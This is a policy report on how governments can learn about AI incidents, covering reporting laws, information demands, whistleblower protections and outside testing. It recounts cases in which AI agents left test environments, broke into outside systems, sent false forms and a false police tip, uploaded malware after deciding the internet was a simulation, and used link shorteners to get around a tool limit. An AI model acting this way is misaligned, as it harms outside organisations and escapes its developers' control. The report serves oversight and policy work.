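In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a hacking test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates OpenAI's public admission to 21 July.

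In an earlier case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files on 18 June. Australia's government learned of it on 10 September.

In one of Anthropic's cases, the company had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on random webpages and carry them out. One Philadelphia police page asked for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model sent one, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. Another test model filed 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August.

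The table shows when people found out. The numbers in brackets are days since the event began, and a dash means there is no firm date.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Those affected found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9) | By 16 July (5) | 16 July (5); OpenAI's role on 21 July (10) |
| Medicare files | 18 June | – | 10 September (84) | – |
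| First visa application | May | Late September (113–152) | 8 October (130–160) | 9 October (131–161) |
| Other 19 applications | August | Late September (21–60) | 8 October (38–68) | 9 October (39–69) |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (81) | 9 October (83) |

The police dates come from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, which adds that the police went public shortly before Anthropic did.

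Sources differ on when Anthropic told the federal government about the visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said the company contacted the department on Thursday 8 October. A White House task force said on Friday 9 October that Anthropic had contacted it "earlier today". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) confirms that the company briefed the White House and notified each agency, but gives no dates. Both dates could be right, since the department and the task force are separate offices.

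In the Philadelphia case, the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed anything, so a stricter reporting deadline could have shortened the delay by nine days at most.

Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* explains that Anthropic found these cases by rereading records of its tests, a review it began only in July, after OpenAI's admission. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports the review's first results. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Cases this rare take work to find. The earliest dated from April,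 and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm hosting the tests had noticed.

### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
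- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first and third don't apply because the attack on Hugging Face didn't physically hurt anyone. The second doesn't apply because the attack fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that the law counts as catastrophic. The fourth comes closest, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and the test was about hacking, not deception. But OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company and the attack showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. A company can dispute both points. The state considered the attack to be below the threshold, according to *California's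 first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own initiative, if doing so demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had risen, so SB 1047 might not have settled the matter either.

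The EU's AI Act uses a different definition. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) lists four outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident counts even if the AI system causes the outcome indirectly, for example if it misreads a scan and a doctor gives the wrong treatment as a result.

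This is broader than California's definition. If an agent opened private health files in Europe, it could breach people's right to data protection without injuring anyone. The EU's code of practice for the largest general-purpose models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the Hugging Face attack well. But the Act covers only models on the market, and OpenAI was still testing some of the models involved, so it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack to the EU.

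Neither California's definition nor the Act's would cover the false tip, because it did no harm. The website marked it as spam, and no detective saw it. It was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't because something else stopped it. The police have not explained why the filter caught the tip, so nobody can be sure it would catch the next one.

Legislators could avoid most of these arguments by defining an incident by what the model did. A developer would have to report whenever its model, without permission, entered an outside system, altered it or sent it false information, or tried to. This definition covers all the cases in the table, and nobody would have to prove an injury or estimate the odds of a catastrophe. It should also cover smaller models, since Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's cheaper ones.

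A broad definition of an incident will bring in many trivial reports. Anthropic's October report describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and others that used link-shortening services to get around a limit in their own web tool. The first needs an immediate report, but the second could go in a monthly list. Singer and colleagues write that how California sorts incident information is among the choices that will shape how it manages risk for years, and they expect incidents to become more frequent.

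### Setting the deadline

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
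| EU code of practice, for the largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | National authorities |
| US securities rules, for public companies | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that the incident matters | The public |

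The EU has postponed its duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028.

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after it found the tip, which would meet a 15-day deadline but not a 72-hour one. A short deadline is reasonable if the first report can also be short. The developer might state only which model was involved, what it did, whether it has stopped and who is affected. The EU's code allows for this by letting developers file a final report up to 60 days after they resolve the incident.

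These deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident or decides that it matters, so they never begin for a company that doesn't look for incidents. A law could fix this by making developers keep records of every test in which a model can reach the internet, and search them within, say, 30 days. With that rule and a 72-hour deadline, the Philadelphia police would have known by 20 August, 48 days earlier than they did. Developers could automate the search. Engadget reports that Anthropic has since built software to detect and block this kind of behaviour.

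A developer should have to notify the victim of an incident as well as the regulator, including when the victim is abroad. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell an organisation that a model has entered its systems. All 50 US states have laws on telling people about data breaches, but these apply only when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, according to the news outlet CNA. In the Medicare case, the affected government went 84 days without knowing that it had a security flaw to fix.

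### The White House's demand

On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up five days earlier, responded to Anthropic's disclosures. Its statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional".

The statement doesn't define an incident, name a law that creates the duty or set a deadline more precise than "immediately". Curi and colleagues note that it also doesn't explain how the government would enforce the rule or penalise a company that broke it. The agreement it refers to, which AI companies signed with Trump in September, is voluntary. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

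In mid-September, CNA found no general US requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. A statement to the press can't normally create such a requirement, so companies probably face political pressure to report this behaviour but little legal risk if they don't.

Later events support this reading. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). On 17 October the task force's head, Jay Clayton, called incident reporting a central priority, but MeriTalk's *AI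 Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was still considering whether to make it mandatory. If the task force uses all 120 days, its recommendations will arrive in mid-February 2027.

Congress has considered several proposals for reporting AI incidents but has not passed a law. In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Growth of AI makes legislation necessary to expand safety measures* (Barnabi, 2024), it would have created a public database of AI security and safety incidents, including near misses. Reporting would have been voluntary, and the bill never passed. CNA describes a newer bill, still pending in September, that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. If Congress takes up Anthropic's draft bill, legislators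 should check that its incident-reporting rules are at least as strong as any state rules they would override.

### Compulsory reports: automated driving

The United States already requires incident reports for one kind of AI. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. Companies originally had one day to report the worst crashes, and a 2025 revision gives them five.

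NHTSA's first figures, published in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 and Honda for 90.

These numbers don't show that Teslas were more dangerous. Tesla had many cars using the technology, and they send it crash data automatically, while some competitors may hear about a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA also didn't know how far people had driven with each system on, so it couldn't calculate crash rates. AI incident reports will have the same problem. A developer that searches 141,006 test runs and reports six break-ins will look worse than one that never searches. Regulators should ask developers how many runs they searched as well as how many incidents they found.

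A company can stay silent about an incident if reporting is voluntary, but a government that requires reports can punish misleading ones. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report.

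However, companies that are required to report tend to disclose no more than they must. NHTSA publishes the crash data but lets companies withhold details that they consider commercially confidential, and Tesla has withheld its written descriptions of what happened. Readers can count Tesla's crashes but often can't learn why they happened. An order to report crashes also leaves out near misses.

### Confidential reports: aviation

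Aviation's system for reporting near misses grew out of a disaster. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

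The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up an incident reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report of what went wrong. NASA's analysts read it, may call the reporter with questions, and then remove identifying details. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it will generally not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, as long as they filed within ten days and the breach was not deliberate. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

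People who report in confidence explain candidly why they made mistakes, which they rarely do on a compulsory form. But nobody knows what share of mistakes people report. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because a rise in reports may only mean that more people are filing them. NASA's scheme also can't expose a bad airline, because NASA removes the identifying details.

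The scheme would need changes to work for AI. Aviation has many airlines and hundreds of thousands of possible reporters, so NASA can disguise who was involved. There are only a few frontier developers, and a report about hundreds of agents attacking a model-hosting company would identify OpenAI even if it didn't name the company. Pilots also have a reason to file first, because they know that a controller or a colleague may report the same event. A developer may lack that reason, since it may be the only one with records of what its model did.

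However, outsiders do sometimes detect incidents involving AI agents. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research lab Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents too, so a lab like Transluce could report its findings to the state if they meet its definition. A developer has more reason to report an incident first when outsiders are likely to notice it.

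Aviation reserves confidential reporting for problems other than accidents. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents immediately, and its investigators publish their findings. AI needs the same division, with compulsory reports when a model enters or deceives an outside system, and a confidential channel for staff who notice a problem that others missed.

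The two kinds of report should go to different offices. The White House task force may find it hard to run a confidential channel, because one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to CNA, the FTC can pursue companies that mislead consumers by hiding dangers in their AI systems. An engineer might worry about admitting a mistake to the task force, as pilots worried about admitting theirs to the FAA.

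### Publishing what the reports teach

Other developers can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. OpenAI's admission on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests, and nine days later Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations. If OpenAI had told only a regulator that kept the report secret, Anthropic might not have checked its tests.

The cause of an incident is usually the most useful thing to publish. In one of the July cases, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. According to Mondaq's account, the model considered whether this would be a real attack but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date, in 2026, looked staged. Other developers can test their own models for the same mistake. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that dismissing evidence that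 the internet was real was a pattern across the incidents. It also gave METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation.

The cause was simpler in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. Any company whose agents use the web could check in an afternoon whether its own instructions have the same gap.

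There are good reasons to leave some details out. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A regulator can accept this if it receives the names and publishes them once the organisations have fixed the weaknesses. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services keeps incident reports out of public records and will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. A yearly summary is too slow to warn other developers about a problem their models may already have, so the office should also send short alerts when it sees a new problem.

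Until governments publish more, the main public sources are databases that volunteers and researchers build from news reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020 and was modeled on incident reporting in aviation. Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index used it to count 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024. The OECD runs a similar monitor, which scans news stories automatically.

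These counts share the biases of press coverage. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself will make the news, but a model that wrongly rejects 500 loan applications may not, because each applicant sees only their own rejection. The rise from 149 to 233 could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering it. Databases that rely on English-language news will also miss much of what happens in non-English-speaking countries.

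The Anthropic cases show how late incidents can enter a database. Before October, a press-based database could not have included the false murder tip, which was sitting in a police spam folder, or the visa applications, which the State Department never processed. The cases all became public on the same day, so a chart of incidents by publication date would show a jump in October, although the models had acted between May and August. The tip also got far more attention than another case in the same report, in which Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency's website without paying the required fee.

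Officials can still use these databases to learn what kinds of failure are possible and to find past cases when they draft a definition. They should not treat the totals as rates, and they need other methods to estimate how many incidents went unreported. The databases would be more useful if each entry recorded who revealed the incident, whether a victim, a journalist, an outside researcher or the developer. If most of a year's new entries came from developers' disclosures, the total would partly reflect how hard those developers had looked for incidents.

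## Obtaining information that a developer holds back

Routine reports leave out whatever the rules don't require and whatever a company decides not to count. A government can demand the missing information from the company or get it from an employee. Employees can also tell officials which records exist, which helps them write better demands.

### Formal demands and what they have produced

| Power | Legal basis | What officials asked | Deadline | Penalty | What became public |
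|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU information request | Article 91 of the AI Act | Security, monitoring, outside testing and training data; later, the number of incidents | Set in each request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The subjects and some recipients |
| FTC study order (2024) | Section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Terms of big technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic | 45 days | A daily fine of several hundred dollars | A staff report a year later |
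| FTC investigative demand (2026) | Section 20 of the FTC Act | Records on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy; executives' testimony | Set in each demand | Contempt, if a company defies a court order to comply | The subjects |
| US Senate subcommittee letter (2026) | Congress's oversight role | 16 questions, plus records on the Hugging Face attack | 22 days | None for ignoring a letter, though lying is a crime | Parts of the letter |
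| Australian hearing (2026) | Parliament's power to call witnesses | Why OpenAI was slow to report a breach | Answers on the day | Fines or up to six months in prison for contempt | The testimony |

The European Commission could not compel developers of general-purpose models to provide information until 2 August 2026, so in May it was still relying on their goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access.

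The Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them.

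The companies replied, and on 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The August questions were about procedures, so a company could answer them by describing good procedures, and the office did not ask for the number of incidents until about ten weeks later.

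In the United States, the FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. It sent such orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). The staff report of January 2025 described contract terms that outsiders had not seen, such as commitments to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud services. In September 2025 the FTC used the same power to ask seven companies how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Study orders are suited to officials who want to understand a whole industry and can wait a year.

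The 2026 inquiry concerns possible breaches of consumer-protection law. The FTC opened it in the summer and sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. On 26 October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC was now demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC had taken no formal action against either company by early November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

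Asking for marketing materials along with safety records lets investigators compare what a company told customers with what it knew. But consumer law is poorly suited to some AI risks. A developer that truthfully says its models are dangerous is not deceiving anyone, and the organisations its agents hack may not be its customers.

Congress can compel answers with a subpoena but usually starts with a letter. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Senators have also discussed a standing power. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a proposal under which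 the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they take reasonable precautions, and could send in government auditors. Nobody had settled what "reasonable" meant, and President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules.

### The Australian hearing

Australia's parliament got public answers fastest. A 12-member committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October, less than two weeks after the prime minister revealed that the company's agents had breached government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. A parliament has little practical power to summon someone who lives abroad.

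Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited to report the Medicare breach because it wanted to understand the facts first. The company learned of the breach in August and emailed a publicly listed address on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon added that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical counterparts instead of ministers. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

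These are useful admissions, but the committee had to take much of the testimony on trust. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed the incidents involving US visa forms and the Philadelphia police, which it had found in late September. Orr's answer may be true, and Anthropic had good reason to tell the American agencies first. But his answer covered only Australian websites, so the committee couldn't learn from it what Anthropic's models had done to other governments.

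### Writing a request that is hard to answer selectively

Suppose an official sends a developer this request:

*Please describe any significant incidents in which your AI agents left a test environment, with examples of the steps you have taken since.*

The company decides what is significant, picks the examples and chooses how far back to look. It can leave out an agent that misbehaved during ordinary office work, because that agent wasn't in a test. A better version would read:

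*List every run between 1 January and 30 September 2026, in training, testing or internal use, in which a model entered an outside system, altered it or sent it false information without permission, or tried to. Include failed attempts, runs you stopped early and runs you do not consider incidents. For each, give:*

- *the date, the model version and whether its safeguards were on*
- *what the model did, and to whose system*
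- *the dates when your staff discovered it, told the system's owner and told any authority*

*State how many runs took place in that period, how many you searched and by what method. List any relevant records that you have deleted or are withholding, with reasons. A named executive must certify by 30 November that the list is complete, and correct it within seven days if you find more.*

Accurate counts can differ when they use different definitions. California's lawsuit refers to more than 80 incidents at OpenAI, while Information Age reports that the company notified more than 100 organisations. Both figures could be accurate, since one incident can affect several organisations, but the AI Office can't use them to answer its question without a shared definition.

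The same form works for safety tests. An official can ask for every run of every biology test on a given model, with dates, including runs that crashed or that staff discarded. A company may have had a sound technical reason to discard a run, but the official needs to know whether the company gave that reason before or after seeing the result.

Asking for everything can produce more than any agency could read. OpenAI, for example, has said it is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. Officials should ask for the list first and then choose which full records to see, including a random sample of the runs that the company marked as clean. If they check 60 of these and all are clean, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of the rest contain a problem (3 ÷ 60).

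This would catch a company that had mislabelled many runs, but not one that had hidden a few. In its first review, Anthropic found about one break-in per 23,500 runs, and ruling out a rate that low would take a sample of about 70,500 runs. For problems that rare, the official needs to search all the records automatically or have an outsider do it.

Investigators can also use other organisations' records to find gaps in what a developer discloses. The FTC's inquiry includes METR, which both OpenAI and Anthropic used to analyse incidents, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency plans to send demands to third parties. Investigators could compare what an evaluator saw with what the developer released. But developers may give evaluators less access in future if an enforcement agency could obtain whatever they share.

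### What keeps staff from speaking

An employee can reveal a record that nobody thought to request, but may have a lot to lose by doing so. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former researcher, told senators that people who signed also had to keep that secret.

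That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the firing may discourage her colleagues from speaking up either way.

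### Three sets of protections

A 2019 EU directive protects whistleblowers and has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office has run an encrypted online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. In the United States, the main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

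| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee, for breaches of the law; only safety staff, for catastrophic risks | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53 and other laws; risks above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Breaches of federal law; security lapses; failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" |
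| Who can receive it | Managers, the attorney general, federal authorities; any government agency for breaches of the law | The company, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Consequences of retaliation | Damages, court orders and state fines of up to $10,000 | Set by each country | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

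The EU's rules protect the widest range of people, including a whistleblower's relatives who might face retaliation. But they mostly cover breaches of law, so an employee who fears a danger that no rule addresses may have no protection. Most frontier developers are American. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but European law may do little to stop their employer from firing them.

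The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would deal with the 2024 dispute most directly, because no contract or company policy could waive its protections and it covers people who have already left. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but argue that the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" gives employers a ready-made defence, because a company could point to almost any response. They also note that the bill leaves out breaches of state law, so reporting a violation of SB 53 might not qualify. The bill also does not clearly cover outside evaluators, who may be the first to notice that a developer has published only its better test results. The researchers also want it to explicitly protect employees' equity and visas.

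### Did late changes hollow out California's law?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, found that legislators narrowed the whistleblower protections in SB 53 between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the final text gives its new protection only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the article, this excludes thousands of people. The article also says that these employees can report four kinds of safety incident, three of which must already have injured or killed someone. The fourth is a predicted catastrophe, and one critic said an employee would have to be able to prove the prediction.

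Scott Wiener replied that the law was a "very bold new step" because it protects people who report dangerous but legal practices. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording. He said that more people might use the protections unfairly if too many had them, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. His office confirmed that he had talked with the trade group TechNet and that Anthropic had given technical help, but neither fact shows who asked for the narrower text.

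The criticism is right about contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing, but is otherwise overstated. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, including a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own framework. Safety staff can also report a catastrophic danger before it causes harm, without proof, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists.

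The law still leaves a large gap between these two protections. Suppose a product engineer learns that the company's agents are sending false forms to government websites. If the company promised in its published framework to monitor for this but doesn't, the engineer can report the broken promise. If the framework doesn't mention such behavior and no other law forbids it, the engineer may have no protection. The child safety problems that worried the fired OpenAI executive would probably not count as a catastrophic risk either.

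The $10,000 fine is also tiny. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the developer far more. Gitau and colleagues suggest federal fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be up to $5 million for the same company.

### What an insider's account can establish

In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, saying that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, said Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at over 10%. That week, members of Congress from both parties called for new rules, including some who rarely speak about AI.

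The two statements are good evidence that some people at Anthropic sincerely hold these fears. Coxon left the industry over them, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as advertising. But neither statement includes a test result that officials could check, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect warnings to the public, so an employee with specific claims might be safer taking them to the attorney general than going public as Coxon did.

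Insiders are most useful about what they saw themselves, such as whether a test took place, who received the results and what a manager decided. They are less reliable about how common a problem is, since they know their own team best, and about why executives acted as they did. The Meta researchers' disclosures were stronger evidence than a resignation letter because the researchers brought documents, though they chose which ones to bring.

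Suppose an engineer tells an agency that a model failed a biology test in March and that the developer left this out of the system card. The agency can check the claim in stages:

1. Ask what the engineer saw personally, what they heard from others, and who else was there.
2. Interview a second person separately. If that person only heard the story from the engineer, there is still only one source.
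3. Demand every biology test on that model from January to June, with dates and results.
4. Compare the reply with the engineer's account and the system card, then ask the company to explain any difference.

Asking for six months of tests also protects the engineer. If the demand were for one memo from one week in March, the company would know that somebody had talked, and might know who.

### The price of using these powers

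An employee who goes to the press could release instructions for a cyberattack along with evidence that the company ignored the danger. Governments can reduce this risk by giving staff a secure channel to officials who can handle such material. California exempts whistleblower reports under SB 53 from public-records requests, which also protects the people who file them. But staff will use such a channel only if they think someone will act on what they send. The EU's directive allows people to go public in some cases when the authorities fail to act, which gives those authorities a reason to reply.

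Some whistleblowers have a grudge, or hope to gain from a lawsuit. An official can note the motive and still check the claim, since a resentful employee can hand over a genuine document. If a law protects only whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they report, it excludes people who make things up but still covers those who make honest mistakes.

Politicians can also misuse investigations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that records showed the agents had followed instructions and had not acted on their own. That was a firm view to express before his agency had sent its document demands. Infobae reported that Anthropic warned prospective investors it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, though companies about to sell shares routinely list many possible risks. However, the FTC sent document demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on the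 same day, and it says people at other AI companies have received demands for testimony similar to Anthropic's. Agencies can make bias easier to spot by asking competitors identical questions and publishing those questions once the case ends.

Finally, companies may write less down if they expect officials or staff to expose what they write. They are more likely to cut back on memos and emails than on the automatic logs of what a model did, which engineers need for their own work. OpenAI and Anthropic both found their agents' break-ins by reviewing such logs. A law could require developers to keep these logs for a few years and to record who approved each release. Officials would then have evidence of what happened and who was responsible, even if nobody had written down their doubts.

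## Testing and measuring without relying on the developer

Formal demands and whistleblowers can reveal records that a developer already has. If the developer never ran a test, someone else has to run it. Outside testers can do this for AI systems, but to learn how those systems affect businesses and workers, governments also need surveys and data from many companies.

### Who tests, and on whose terms

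A developer can keep a lot of control over outside testing. Before relying on the results, an official should find out who chose the tests, what access the testers had, who could delay the report and who paid.

| Tester | Who chooses the tests | Access | Who can hold up publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The institute | Often a model before its release, sometimes with safeguards off, if the developer agrees | The institute decides, within terms that are mostly unpublished | Taxpayers |
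| Evaluators who work with developers, such as METR | Usually the evaluator, after talks with the developer | Early models and sometimes internal records | Sometimes the developer | Developers, in fees or free computing credits, and charities |
| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | The law sets the subject and the auditor sets the method | Unredacted safety documents | The developer publishes the report and chooses the redactions | The developer |
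| Independent researchers | The researcher | Whatever any customer can use, or published weights | Nobody, but the developer can close the researcher's account | Universities, charities and governments |

Developers sometimes use their control over publication. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. This doesn't mean OpenAI changed the findings, but readers should know about it.

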